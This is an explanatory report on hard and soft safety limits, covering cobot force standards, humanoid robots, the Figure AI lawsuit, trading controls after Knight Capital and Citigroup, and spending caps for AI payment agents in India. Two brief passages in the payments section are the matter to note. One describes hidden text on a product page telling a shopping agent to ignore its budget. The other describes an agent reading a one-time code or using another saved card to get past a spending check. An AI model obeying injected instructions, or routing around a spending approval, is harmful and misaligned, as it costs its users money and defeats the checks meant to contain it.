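Most cobots are strong enough to exceed the limits. Their software monitors speed and force and stops the arm when either gets too high, so the protection is only as reliable as the control system. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 divides robots into two classes partly for this reason. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, Class I is for "very weak robots" that pose no significant hazard, and Class II is for all others. The class depends on the arm's mass, maximum force and top speed, according to IDEC, a maker of safety switches.

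A Class I robot is allowed less reliable controls. Its safety functions usually have to reach only PL b, the second-lowest of five grades, which allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours. PL d, the grade designers commonly use for stronger robots, allows at most one. Class I is therefore a threshold for lighter requirements, like the 250-gram limit for drones. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the new edition also specifies a test of the greatest force a Class I arm can exert, so the manufacturer has to show that the arm is weak enough to qualify. The edition's new cybersecurity requirements matter most for Class II robots, which depend on software to limit their force.

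### Robots in the home

None of these limits automatically applies to a robot that folds laundry. Hartmann and colleagues report that the first part of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots that interact with the public. According to ISO (2025), the second part does not apply where "the public or non-working adults have access".

Home robots have had their own standard, ISO 13482, since 2014. It covers personal care robots, which include mobile servants, wearable devices that help people move, and machines that carry a person. It excludes anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour. The standard relies mainly on the manufacturer's own risk assessment and has no table of limits like the one for factory robots. A draft revision widens the scope to service robots in general.

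A manufacturer could use the factory limits, but they are based on healthy adults who expected to be touched. A robot that keeps its arms low to avoid adults' heads may be moving them level with a toddler's face, which is at the height of an adult's hip. A robot that shares a home with small children would probably have to observe the face limit all the time, and at 0.10 metres per second, chores such as loading a dishwasher would be slow.

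#### Lawnmowers

Limiting the kinetic energy of a robot's body can do little to protect people when the danger lies in its tool. Robot lawnmowers, which are already common, are an example. A 10-kilogram mower travelling at 0.4 metres per second has 0.8 joules of kinetic energy, and a bump from it would hardly hurt. A 3-gram blade spinning under it at 25 metres per second has about 0.9 joules, but it delivers that energy through a sharp edge, and the motor immediately replaces what the blade loses.

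The international standard for these mowers, IEC 60335-2-107, requires the blades to stop when somebody lifts the machine and includes requirements for keeping hands and feet away from them. The blades must still be able to cut grass, so safety depends on the sensors and guards working and on people keeping small children off the lawn while the mower runs.

#### Humanoids

Cutting the power to an industrial arm makes it safe, because brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it falls over if somebody cuts its power. If a 60-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, 300 times what the chest may absorb under ISO/TS 15066. No limit on the force of its motors can prevent this, because the energy comes from gravity.

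ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively. Its drafters have to decide what an emergency stop should do. The robot could sit down under control before switching off, but it would need power and working software for a second or two after someone pressed the button. A lighter robot helps whichever stop they choose, because halving the weight halves the energy of a fall.

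The humanoid manufacturer 1X put its home robot Neo on sale in October 2025 and promotes it partly for being light. Neo weighs about 30 kilograms, has a soft covering and moves its joints with motor-driven tendons, which the company presents as gentler than rigid gears. The covering helps in a collision because it spreads the contact and makes the impact last longer. But 1X also advertised that Neo could lift about 70 kilograms, which takes nearly 690 newtons, almost five times the clamping limit for the chest. The covering would do little to reduce the force of a slow squeeze, so the owner would be relying on software to limit it.

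#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to machines in homes as well as factories and, unlike a standard, it is binding. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from moving parts but contains no figures for force or pressure, so manufacturers will presumably take those from the standards.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This could include a learned model that controls when a robot slows down near a child, but it does not include a fixed limit on a motor's torque. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep the safety limit simple and separate from the AI that selects the robot's movements.

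### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure AI, a Californian company valued at $39 billion, builds humanoids for factories and wants to put them in homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that it fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous.

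Gruendel says that in July 2025 he tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. The complaint, as quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that the force was more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

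The press reports give neither the force in newtons nor the part of the body whose pain threshold Gruendel used, so his result is hard to compare with the ISO limits. Force rises in proportion to speed in the contact model, so if "the threshold of pain" means the limit in ISO/TS 15066, the robot would have been moving at about 20 times the permitted speed, with 400 times the permitted energy. A hard human punch would also exceed the limits many times over. The claim about skull fractures is therefore more serious, and it is based on Gruendel's own calculation.

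Gruendel also says that he found no formal risk assessment or incident reporting at Figure when he arrived, and that colleagues began bringing their safety worries directly to him. He claims that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because the engineer disliked its appearance, Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a post on a robotics blog, the complaint also says that Figure dropped plans to certify an emergency stop and that employees worked near the robots without barriers. If these allegations are true, the robots were strong enough to injure staff, and the company had no reliable way to keep them apart.

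Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says that Figure cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him, and that he had received a good review and a $10,000 raise a few weeks earlier. A court could decide the case on the reason for his dismissal without determining how hard the robot hits, since Figure could have dismissed him for poor performance even if he was right about the forces, or for his warning even if it was mistaken.

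By early December 2026 no court had tested his claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock. Figure has since moved to a newer model, Figure 03. In September the company reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 trials in 30 homes where they had not trained. In November Adcock said he hoped the robots could do several hours of chores in any home within six months. He also said consumer sales would have to wait until they were proven safe and reliable.

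Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks humanoids are still far from safe in homes. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a Chinese article critical of Figure, reports that he said he would not let one near his grandchildren. A Roomba can operate around children because it is low, light and too weak to do much harm. A humanoid that can carry a full laundry basket needs far more strength, so its owner has to rely on the software to use that strength gently.

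## Order and exposure limits for automated trading

Trading programs decide when to buy or sell shares and other securities, at what price and in what quantity. They have no physical parts to restrict, so any limit on what they can do has to be in software. Most professional trading now uses them, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's securities markets regulator. US law has required numerical limits on this kind of trading since 2011, probably longer than on any other software that acts by itself.

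The limits apply to orders and exposure. An order is an instruction to buy or sell, and an execution is the trade that results when someone takes the other side. Exposure is roughly the amount of money at risk if prices move or a customer cannot pay.

### The US Market Access Rule

Investors usually reach a US exchange through a broker, which is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier. By 2010 some brokers were letting hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to the exchange under that identifier with no checks at all, a practice traders called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, worked out what a fault could do in SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Suppose a program malfunctions and places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices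 for two minutes:

1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. A broker has to set an aggregate credit threshold for each customer and an aggregate capital threshold for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed them. It also has to check orders, mostly one at a time, for signs of a mistake, and reject those whose price or size is out of range or that duplicate earlier ones. The SEC gave the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000.

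The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund cannot raise its own limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) lets a broker delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. However, a broker trading with its own money sets its own limit.

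One commenter wanted brokers to count only executed trades towards exposure limits. The SEC refused because a fast program can send many orders before the first executions are reported, so brokers must count orders when they are entered. Counting every order in full would make the limit unworkable for strategies that cancel most of their orders, so the SEC lets brokers discount orders by the likelihood that they will execute. If a customer has $5 million of open orders and the broker's model predicts that 10% will execute, only $500,000 counts towards the limit. The limit therefore depends on a forecast, and if a sudden price move executed all the orders, the customer's exposure would be ten times the amount counted.

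The SEC allowed a cruder method for customers who trade in several places. A broker can divide a $1 million limit among five exchanges at $200,000 each, as long as it never moves unused amounts between exchanges. The total then stays within $1 million even if the five checks run independently.

The rule contains no dollar figures because the SEC thought that a single limit could not suit every broker. Each broker chooses its own thresholds after looking at the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. An inspector therefore has to judge whether a broker's threshold is "appropriate" and cannot simply measure compliance, as one can by weighing a drone.

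### The EU's limits on orders and messages

EU law is more specific about which quantities a firm must cap, though it also leaves the numbers to the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires these controls for firms that trade by algorithm:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | blocks orders priced outside a set range |
| Maximum order value | blocks orders worth an unusually large amount |
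| Maximum order volume | blocks orders for an unusually large quantity |
| Message limit | caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends |
| Repeated-execution throttle | disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Kill function | cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at once |

Several of these limits correspond to terms in the harm inequality. A cap on order value restricts what one action can do, while the message limit and the throttle restrict the number of actions. A firm that allows at most €1 million per order and 100 orders before the system shuts down cannot trade more than €100 million by accident, whatever the program does.

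Message limits also protect the exchange's computers, because an order cancelled a moment later creates little exposure but still takes capacity to process. The EU rules, as published on Better Regulation, require exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires them to run their own checks on price, order value and order volume. A large order therefore has to pass limits controlled by both the trading firm and the exchange, and the exchange's limits still apply if there is a fault at the firm.

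Two of the EU controls are weaker than they sound. The kill function cannot undo a trade, so a firm that uses it late still owns whatever it has bought. The block on orders is a hard limit only for the trader, because the firm may let a blocked order through in exceptional circumstances if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

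Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Market Access Rule had applied to it for a year when a software error cost it more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

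In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. With no counter to stop it, the old code kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

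From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. While trying to fix the problem later, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million executions, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

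A limit on the size of each order would not have stopped these orders, because the average execution was for only about 100 shares. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit on its total position, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders. The software that staff used to watch positions fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Exceeding the $2 million limit triggered no warning, so it was not even a soft limit by the definitions used here.

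If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router in under a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same rate on $2 million would have been a loss of about $140,000. A limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, because the account held positions from several sources. Even a block at $100 million would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million.

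The location of the checks mattered as much as their numerical limits. Knight checked for erroneous orders in the systems that fed its router, but the fault arose inside the router, after those checks. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One control capped each order's price at 9.5% from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the market opened.

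Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks it made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some people paid more than they otherwise would have and others paid less. SEC (2013) reports that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the Market Access Rule. Its trading loss was 38 times larger, and the risk of such losses gives firms their own strong reason to set limits that work. Yet when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October because a trading desk mistakenly used test data, it fixed that problem without reviewing its controls more widely.

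### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's limits failed because they were not connected to the orders. Citigroup's London trading arm had working hard and soft limits, and a typing error tested both. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives a minute-by-minute account.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units instead of the field for the basket's value. One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but a data feed was down and the system had set the price to −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

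| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader overrode the soft warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by other controls once trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
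| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and the trader could not override them. The soft limits were much tighter, but the trader could override their warnings. One warning appeared if the whole basket exceeded $100 million. This basket was 4,440 times that size, but without the data feed the warning could not display its value. The warning was also one of 711 messages in a pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final box gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

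The soft limits had sensible thresholds but stopped nothing. The hard limits blocked more than half of the basket, even though their thresholds were far too high. The $2 billion limit blocked orders only because some companies made up a much larger share of the index than others. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly over the 349 orders, each would have been about $1.3 billion, and none would have exceeded the limit.

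Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it in the two years since. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

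The trading algorithm also helped, though nobody had intended it as a safety device. It was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after selling began. The staff responsible for monitoring the orders did not raise the alarm before then. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

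An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024), so the fines exceeded the loss. The authority's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority.

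Within two weeks, Citigroup introduced the $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The basket limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times the amount sold as the index fell. It would stop a repeat of this mistake, but only the other controls could catch a mistaken basket of $3 billion.

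### What the limits miss

A firm can get round a limit on single orders by splitting them. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that in May 2018 Citigroup sent a European exchange an order to buy about 3.5 million shares in one company, which exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. The exchange rejected the order, so Citigroup's staff split it in two and sent it again. The first half went through, but the second missed the closing auction, and nobody noticed in time that the exchange had also rejected a matching order to sell. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

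The exchange's limit worked as written, but it only made Citigroup send two orders instead of one. Citigroup's own review later recommended software that would split large orders automatically. Splitting orders this way was lawful and even reasonable, since big investors have to divide their trades somehow, but a cap on the size of each order limits the total only if something also counts the orders.

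Size limits also do little against market manipulation, which a trader can carry out with orders of ordinary size. The European Commission's regulation separately requires software that looks for suspicious patterns. The software's alerts may come as late as the next trading day, so it helps catch manipulators but does not block their orders.

A harder problem is a loss that spreads across many firms while each stays within its limits. On 6 May 2010, six months before the SEC adopted its rule, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. A joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator later found that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period,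 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

A cap on each firm's exposure would probably have allowed most of that trading, because the firms held little at any one time. A message limit might have slowed it, but each firm sets its limit to suit its own business, and none of them can see the total. The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. An exchange can do this because it sees every firm's orders in its own market. The EU now requires exchanges to have ways to manage volatility, but a pause on one exchange does not necessarily stop trading in related securities elsewhere.

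### Recent findings and the use of AI

British and EU supervisors have both checked whether firms' limits work, with somewhat different results. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server that every order had to pass through before leaving the firm, which is roughly what Knight lacked. The weaknesses were organisational. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

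The EU review in 2024 was a response to the market fall of May 2022. ESMA reported that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Its guidance of February 2026 addresses several of the faults in the Citigroup case. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to evade a hard block by splitting an order. Soft warnings should take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order, and repeated warnings should alert the monitoring staff. Firms also have to count smaller orders cumulatively, according to Deloitte's client summary, *Mind the Gaps*. The guidance is not binding, and firms still choose their own numbers.

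In the same document, ESMA says AI has transformed algorithmic trading. The EU's trading rules do not mention AI, and its AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. A firm that trades with a neural network therefore has to apply the same order limits as one that uses a few simple rules. This seems sensible for these limits, since a cap on order value works even if no one knows why the program placed the order.

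ESMA is more concerned about testing. A firm has to retest an algorithm after any material change, but a model that adjusts itself gradually may come to trade quite differently without any single change large enough to trigger a test. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a model, and expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their trading decisions. Order limits give some protection if the tests miss a problem, but they also need review, because a threshold chosen for last year's model may be much too loose for this year's.

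## Payment limits for software agents

Consumers can now let an AI agent pay for groceries or a taxi without approving each purchase, and a spending limit is the most direct way to contain its mistakes. Trading regulators let each firm choose its own order limits, but in India the central bank and the operator of the main payment network set limits in rupees that apply to everyone.

That network is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs it. The payer typically scans a merchant's code with a phone app and enters a PIN. *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that UPI handled 24.51 billion payments worth 29.82 trillion rupees ($314 billion) in August 2026. The average payment was therefore about 1,200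 rupees ($13).

### India's existing limits

UPI Circle, which NPCI introduced in 2024, lets an account holder share access to the account with someone they trust, within set limits. In October 2025 NPCI extended it to software and internet-connected devices, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's summary, *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025). Each program or device may spend up to 5,000 rupees ($53) per payment and 15,000 rupees ($158) per month. During the first 24 hours it may spend only 5,000 rupees in total, which presumably gives the user time to notice if something has gone wrong with the delegation. An account holder can authorise up to five programs or devices. These can pay only merchants in India, so a scam cannot make an agent send money to a private individual or to anyone abroad.

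NPCI must approve each product before anyone can link it, and planned to start with a small group of users. It had not published a list of approved products when Khaitan & Co wrote its summary in November 2025.

A second mechanism, UPI Reserve Pay, sets money aside before the agent spends it. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* says a customer reserves an amount with one merchant, which can then take several payments from it. The money can come from a bank account, a credit card or a pre-approved credit line, so an agent may be spending borrowed money. The payment company Razorpay's documentation, *UPI Reserve Pay*, gives a maximum of 10,000 rupees ($105) for up to 90 days. The customer enters a PIN once to reserve the money, and later payments need no further authentication. Razorpay's examples include purchases through ChatGPT and Gemini.

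Not every UPI user can create such a block. Google Pay and PhonePe handle about three-quarters of UPI payments, but *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, published by the payment company Pine Labs, lists support in both apps as "coming soon". It also lists only nine merchant categories that can use Reserve Pay, including groceries, pharmacies and taxis.

Recurring payments, such as subscriptions and utility bills, have a separate limit. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, issued a framework on 21 April 2026 that covers cards, prepaid accounts and UPI, according to KPMG's *Reserve Bank of India (RBI) Digital Payments*. Once a customer has authorised a series of payments, a merchant can collect up to 15,000 rupees at a time without fresh authentication, Business Today's *RBI caps recurring payments at ₹15,000 without OTP under new e-mandate framework* (2026) reports. The limit is 100,000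 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. A larger payment can still go ahead if the customer approves it, usually with a one-time code.

This rule applies to any agent that pays through a recurring mandate, although the RBI did not write it for AI agents. The customer also gets a notice at least 24 hours before each payment, with the merchant's name and the amount, and can cancel. Reserve Pay has no such notice, according to Pine Labs. This seems unavoidable, because a customer booking a taxi can't wait a day for the payment.

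### The most an agent could spend

These rules make the worst case easy to calculate, at least for payments that go through them.

| What the user has authorised | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|
| One Reserve Pay block | 10,000 rupees ($105) |
| Five blocks, if banks allowed them | 50,000 rupees ($527) |
| One program under UPI Circle | 15,000 rupees ($158) a month |
| Five programs under UPI Circle | 75,000 rupees ($791) a month |
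| One recurring mandate | 15,000 rupees per payment, times the number of payments |

The second row is hypothetical for now. Pine Labs says that banks currently allow only one block per user but will relax this. Each block covers a single merchant, so someone who uses an agent at ten shops would need ten blocks, which could total up to 100,000 rupees. The 10,000-rupee figure is a per-unit limit, and it is also an aggregate limit only while banks allow one block per user.

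The 90-day period does little to slow the spending, because a faulty agent could use up the whole block on the first day. It could not then create another without the customer's PIN, so the total over a year depends on how often the customer agrees to reserve more. UPI Circle's allowance, by contrast, renews every month without anyone's approval. If it resets on a fixed date, an agent could spend 15,000 rupees on the last day of one month and another 15,000 on the first day of the next.

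Users can also reserve less than the maximum the rules allow. In Razorpay's example, a customer reserves 2,000 rupees a month for groceries, which caps the possible loss at a fifth of that maximum.

The loss from an agent's purchase can be smaller or larger than the amount spent. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) reports that Pine Labs launched P3P, its own protocol for agent payments, in June 2026, and that the first business to use it was Gullak, which sells digital gold. Gullak's customers can tell an agent to buy gold when it reaches a target price. If the agent buys at the wrong price, the customer can resell the gold and lose only the difference, whereas an unwanted meal is soon worthless. The loss can exceed the amount spent if, for example, the blocked money was needed for rent.

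Stopping an agent partway through spending a block may be harder than it should be. NPCI requires a notification for every debit and shows customers removing a block in either the merchant's app or their UPI app. Pine Labs says that the UPI app has no such option and that customers have to ask the merchant, which would be a poor arrangement if the faulty agent belonged to the merchant. Notifications are also slow protection against software, since an agent that made ten purchases of 1,000 rupees in a minute would empty the block before most people had read the first message.

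### The postponed protocol

NPCI is also developing the Unified Agentic Protocol, a common system for agent payments. Most public information about it comes from unnamed sources. According to Deccan Chronicle, three of them told Reuters at the start of September 2026 that the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and include spending limits, identity checks and audit trails. It would first cover small, frequent purchases such as groceries. The sources also said that the 10,000-rupee cap and the 90-day period might change for agents.

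NPCI had planned to launch the protocol on 10 September at a conference in Mumbai. The evening before, it told the industry the launch was off, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The protocol needs the RBI's clearance, and NPCI expected to spend a few months on concerns about user protection and liability before asking for it again. The protocol had apparently not launched by early December.

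Agents can already use UPI through P3P and Reserve Pay despite the delay, but India lacks a shared way to recognise an agent and establish what its user has allowed it to do. The protocol would include a registry of approved agents and the companies that operate them. But 商傳媒's *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out that a registry would not by itself settle questions of consent, transaction limits, mistaken purchases or liability.

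### China's industry convention

China has also started with identity. On 24 August 2026, its state-backed payment association issued the country's first industry guidelines for payments by AI agents, according to Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). The guidelines introduce a "know your agent" mechanism, whose name echoes the "know your customer" checks banks run on people who open accounts. They are meant to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions when agents book flights or order food.

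The convention is not law, but it probably carries more weight than an ordinary trade body's advice because the association wrote it under the guidance of the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Four days later, Caixin Global's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the financial sector to establish unified rules and standards for agent payments, so the bank evidently thought more was needed.

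An identity check can stop an impostor from using someone's account, and a spending limit restricts how much a genuine agent can spend by mistake. India's UPI Circle has both. Before every debit, the user's bank must verify the identity of the program and the user, and the rupee limits apply even if the program and the user are genuine.

### Where the limit is enforced

*When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, a newspaper column by Seth (2026), gives the example of a user who tells an agent to keep weekly grocery spending below 2,000 rupees. If that limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the language model receives it as text along with the rest of its input. The model may add up the purchases wrongly, or leave out an earlier purchase or the delivery charge. A dishonest seller could also hide text in a product page telling the agent to ignore its budget, and models sometimes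 follow such instructions.

If the same user reserves 2,000 rupees for the grocer through Reserve Pay, none of these mistakes can take the total above 2,000. The bank holds a fixed sum for the merchant to collect from, and each debit reduces it. The agent does not keep the record of what remains and cannot change it. The reserve is therefore a hard limit under the definitions used for drones and trading, while the instruction is at best an unreliable soft limit.

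The same principle works outside India. A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for a particular purpose, often with its own spending limit, and the issuer declines any charge above that limit. Where a payment needs a digital signature, the payment service can keep the signing key away from the agent and check the running total before it signs. In each case, the agent must be unable to pay without passing the check. Knight Capital's router could send orders to the exchanges without passing the firm's position limit.

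International card companies have concentrated on the related problem of how merchants can tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. A merchant that recognises an agent still needs someone else to check how much the agent may spend. Visa and Mastercard are developing standards for agent payments, and Google has announced one called the Agent Payments Protocol, according to Business Standard. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are also working on a framework to let their methods of identifying agents work together, 商傳媒 reports.

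A bank's check also covers only the payment route it controls. An agent that can operate its user's phone may find a saved credit card in another shop's app and pay with that, outside the 2,000-rupee reserve. The RBI's threshold for recurring payments relies on a person approving anything larger, often by entering a code sent to their phone. An agent with access to the user's text messages might be able to read and enter the code. The calculations above therefore hold only if the agent has no other way to pay and cannot approve its own requests.

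### Bounded action authority

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a general version of these limits for companies whose agents deal with customers. Such an agent might issue refunds, raise credit limits or settle disputes. They call the control "bounded action authority". The company assigns each action a a consequence v(a), usually in money, and the agent may carry it out alone only if:

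v(a) ≤ κ

Here κ (kappa) is a fixed ceiling for that agent. Any action above it goes to a human, who can approve or refuse it, however confident the agent is. The paper also recommends a kill switch that stops an agent when signals inside the model suggest it is unsure, but an agent can be confident and wrong. For example, it might confidently treat a customer's vague complaint as a request to close the account. The kill switch would not catch this mistake, but a low enough ceiling would send the action to a human.

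Many small actions can add up to a large loss, so the proposal includes a second ceiling, K, on the total over a recent period:

sum of v(a) over the period ≤ K

If the agent exceeds K, it may not act alone again until somebody has reviewed what happened. UPI Circle has much the same structure, with κ at 5,000 rupees and K at 15,000, so an agent can make three payments of the maximum size each month. Aldridge and Krawciw, however, specify a rolling period, such as the previous 30 days, which prevents an agent from spending a full allowance just before a reset date and another just after it.

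They also want someone other than the agent's developers to set both ceilings, and recommend lower ones for agents that act with less supervision. Both suggestions are sensible, but the paper does not test the control. Its simulations concern other parts of the framework, and it supports bounded action authority with argument and with cases such as a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

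That case shows how hard v(a) can be to measure. A refund has an obvious value, but a chatbot that misstates the refund policy pays out nothing at the time. The cost arises only when customers rely on the statement, and a thousand might. The paper recommends a severity scale for actions without a price, such as suspending an account. Somebody has to choose the scores, and they will probably give a low one to a statement that seems harmless.

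An employee who has to approve hundreds of refunds a day may become as careless as the Citigroup trader who clicked through the soft warnings. A higher limit produces fewer requests, so each one may get more attention, but it also allows larger mistakes without review. UPI's 5,000-rupee limit seems a reasonable balance because it is about four times the average payment, so most everyday purchases would fit under it.

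Neither κ nor K for a single agent addresses an error that affects many users at once. If a faulty update caused a popular shopping agent to empty a full Reserve Pay block for each of 10 million people, the agent would spend 100 billion rupees (about $1.05 billion) without exceeding any account's limit. For this reason, Aldridge and Krawciw recommend monitoring the total across agents built on the same model, but a company can do this only for its own agents. NPCI is better placed to do it because every UPI payment passes through its network. If its planned registry gave each agent an identity, NPCI could track spending by agent and pause one that was behaving strangely, much as an exchange can pause trading.

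### Unwanted purchases within the limit

A spending limit caps how much an agent spends but doesn't ensure that its user wants what it buys. Seth asks what happens if an agent orders a cheaper product than the one a household normally buys. The agent has stayed within budget and may have saved money, but the user has a product they didn't want.

Instructions to an agent nearly always leave some decisions open. "Ensure the usual household items are replenished" does not settle whether a different brand of rice is acceptable, or whether to buy more when the price has doubled. More detailed rules would leave the agent less discretion and so less room for mistakes, but a user who has to specify the brand, size and maximum price of every item saves little work by delegating.

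Limits on merchants and categories somewhat restrict what an agent can buy. An agent with money reserved for a grocer cannot buy a television from an electronics shop, but it can still order 40 kilograms of onions. Restricting an agent to one merchant hardly narrows its choice if that merchant is an online marketplace that sells almost everything.

A lower limit reduces the cost of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. This may be good enough for groceries. An unwanted item priced at the average UPI payment would cost $13, and many people would accept a few of those a year in return for never having to order detergent again. A cap works less well for someone on a low income, because the 10,000-rupee limit is the same for everyone and would pay for five weeks of groceries at the budget in Seth's example.

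### Who bears the loss

Indian rules protect customers fairly well against payments they did not authorise. According to Business Today, the RBI has extended its zero-liability policy to recurring mandates, so a customer who promptly reports a fraudulent debit does not have to pay for it. UPI Circle requires an online system for disputes and compensation for failed transactions.

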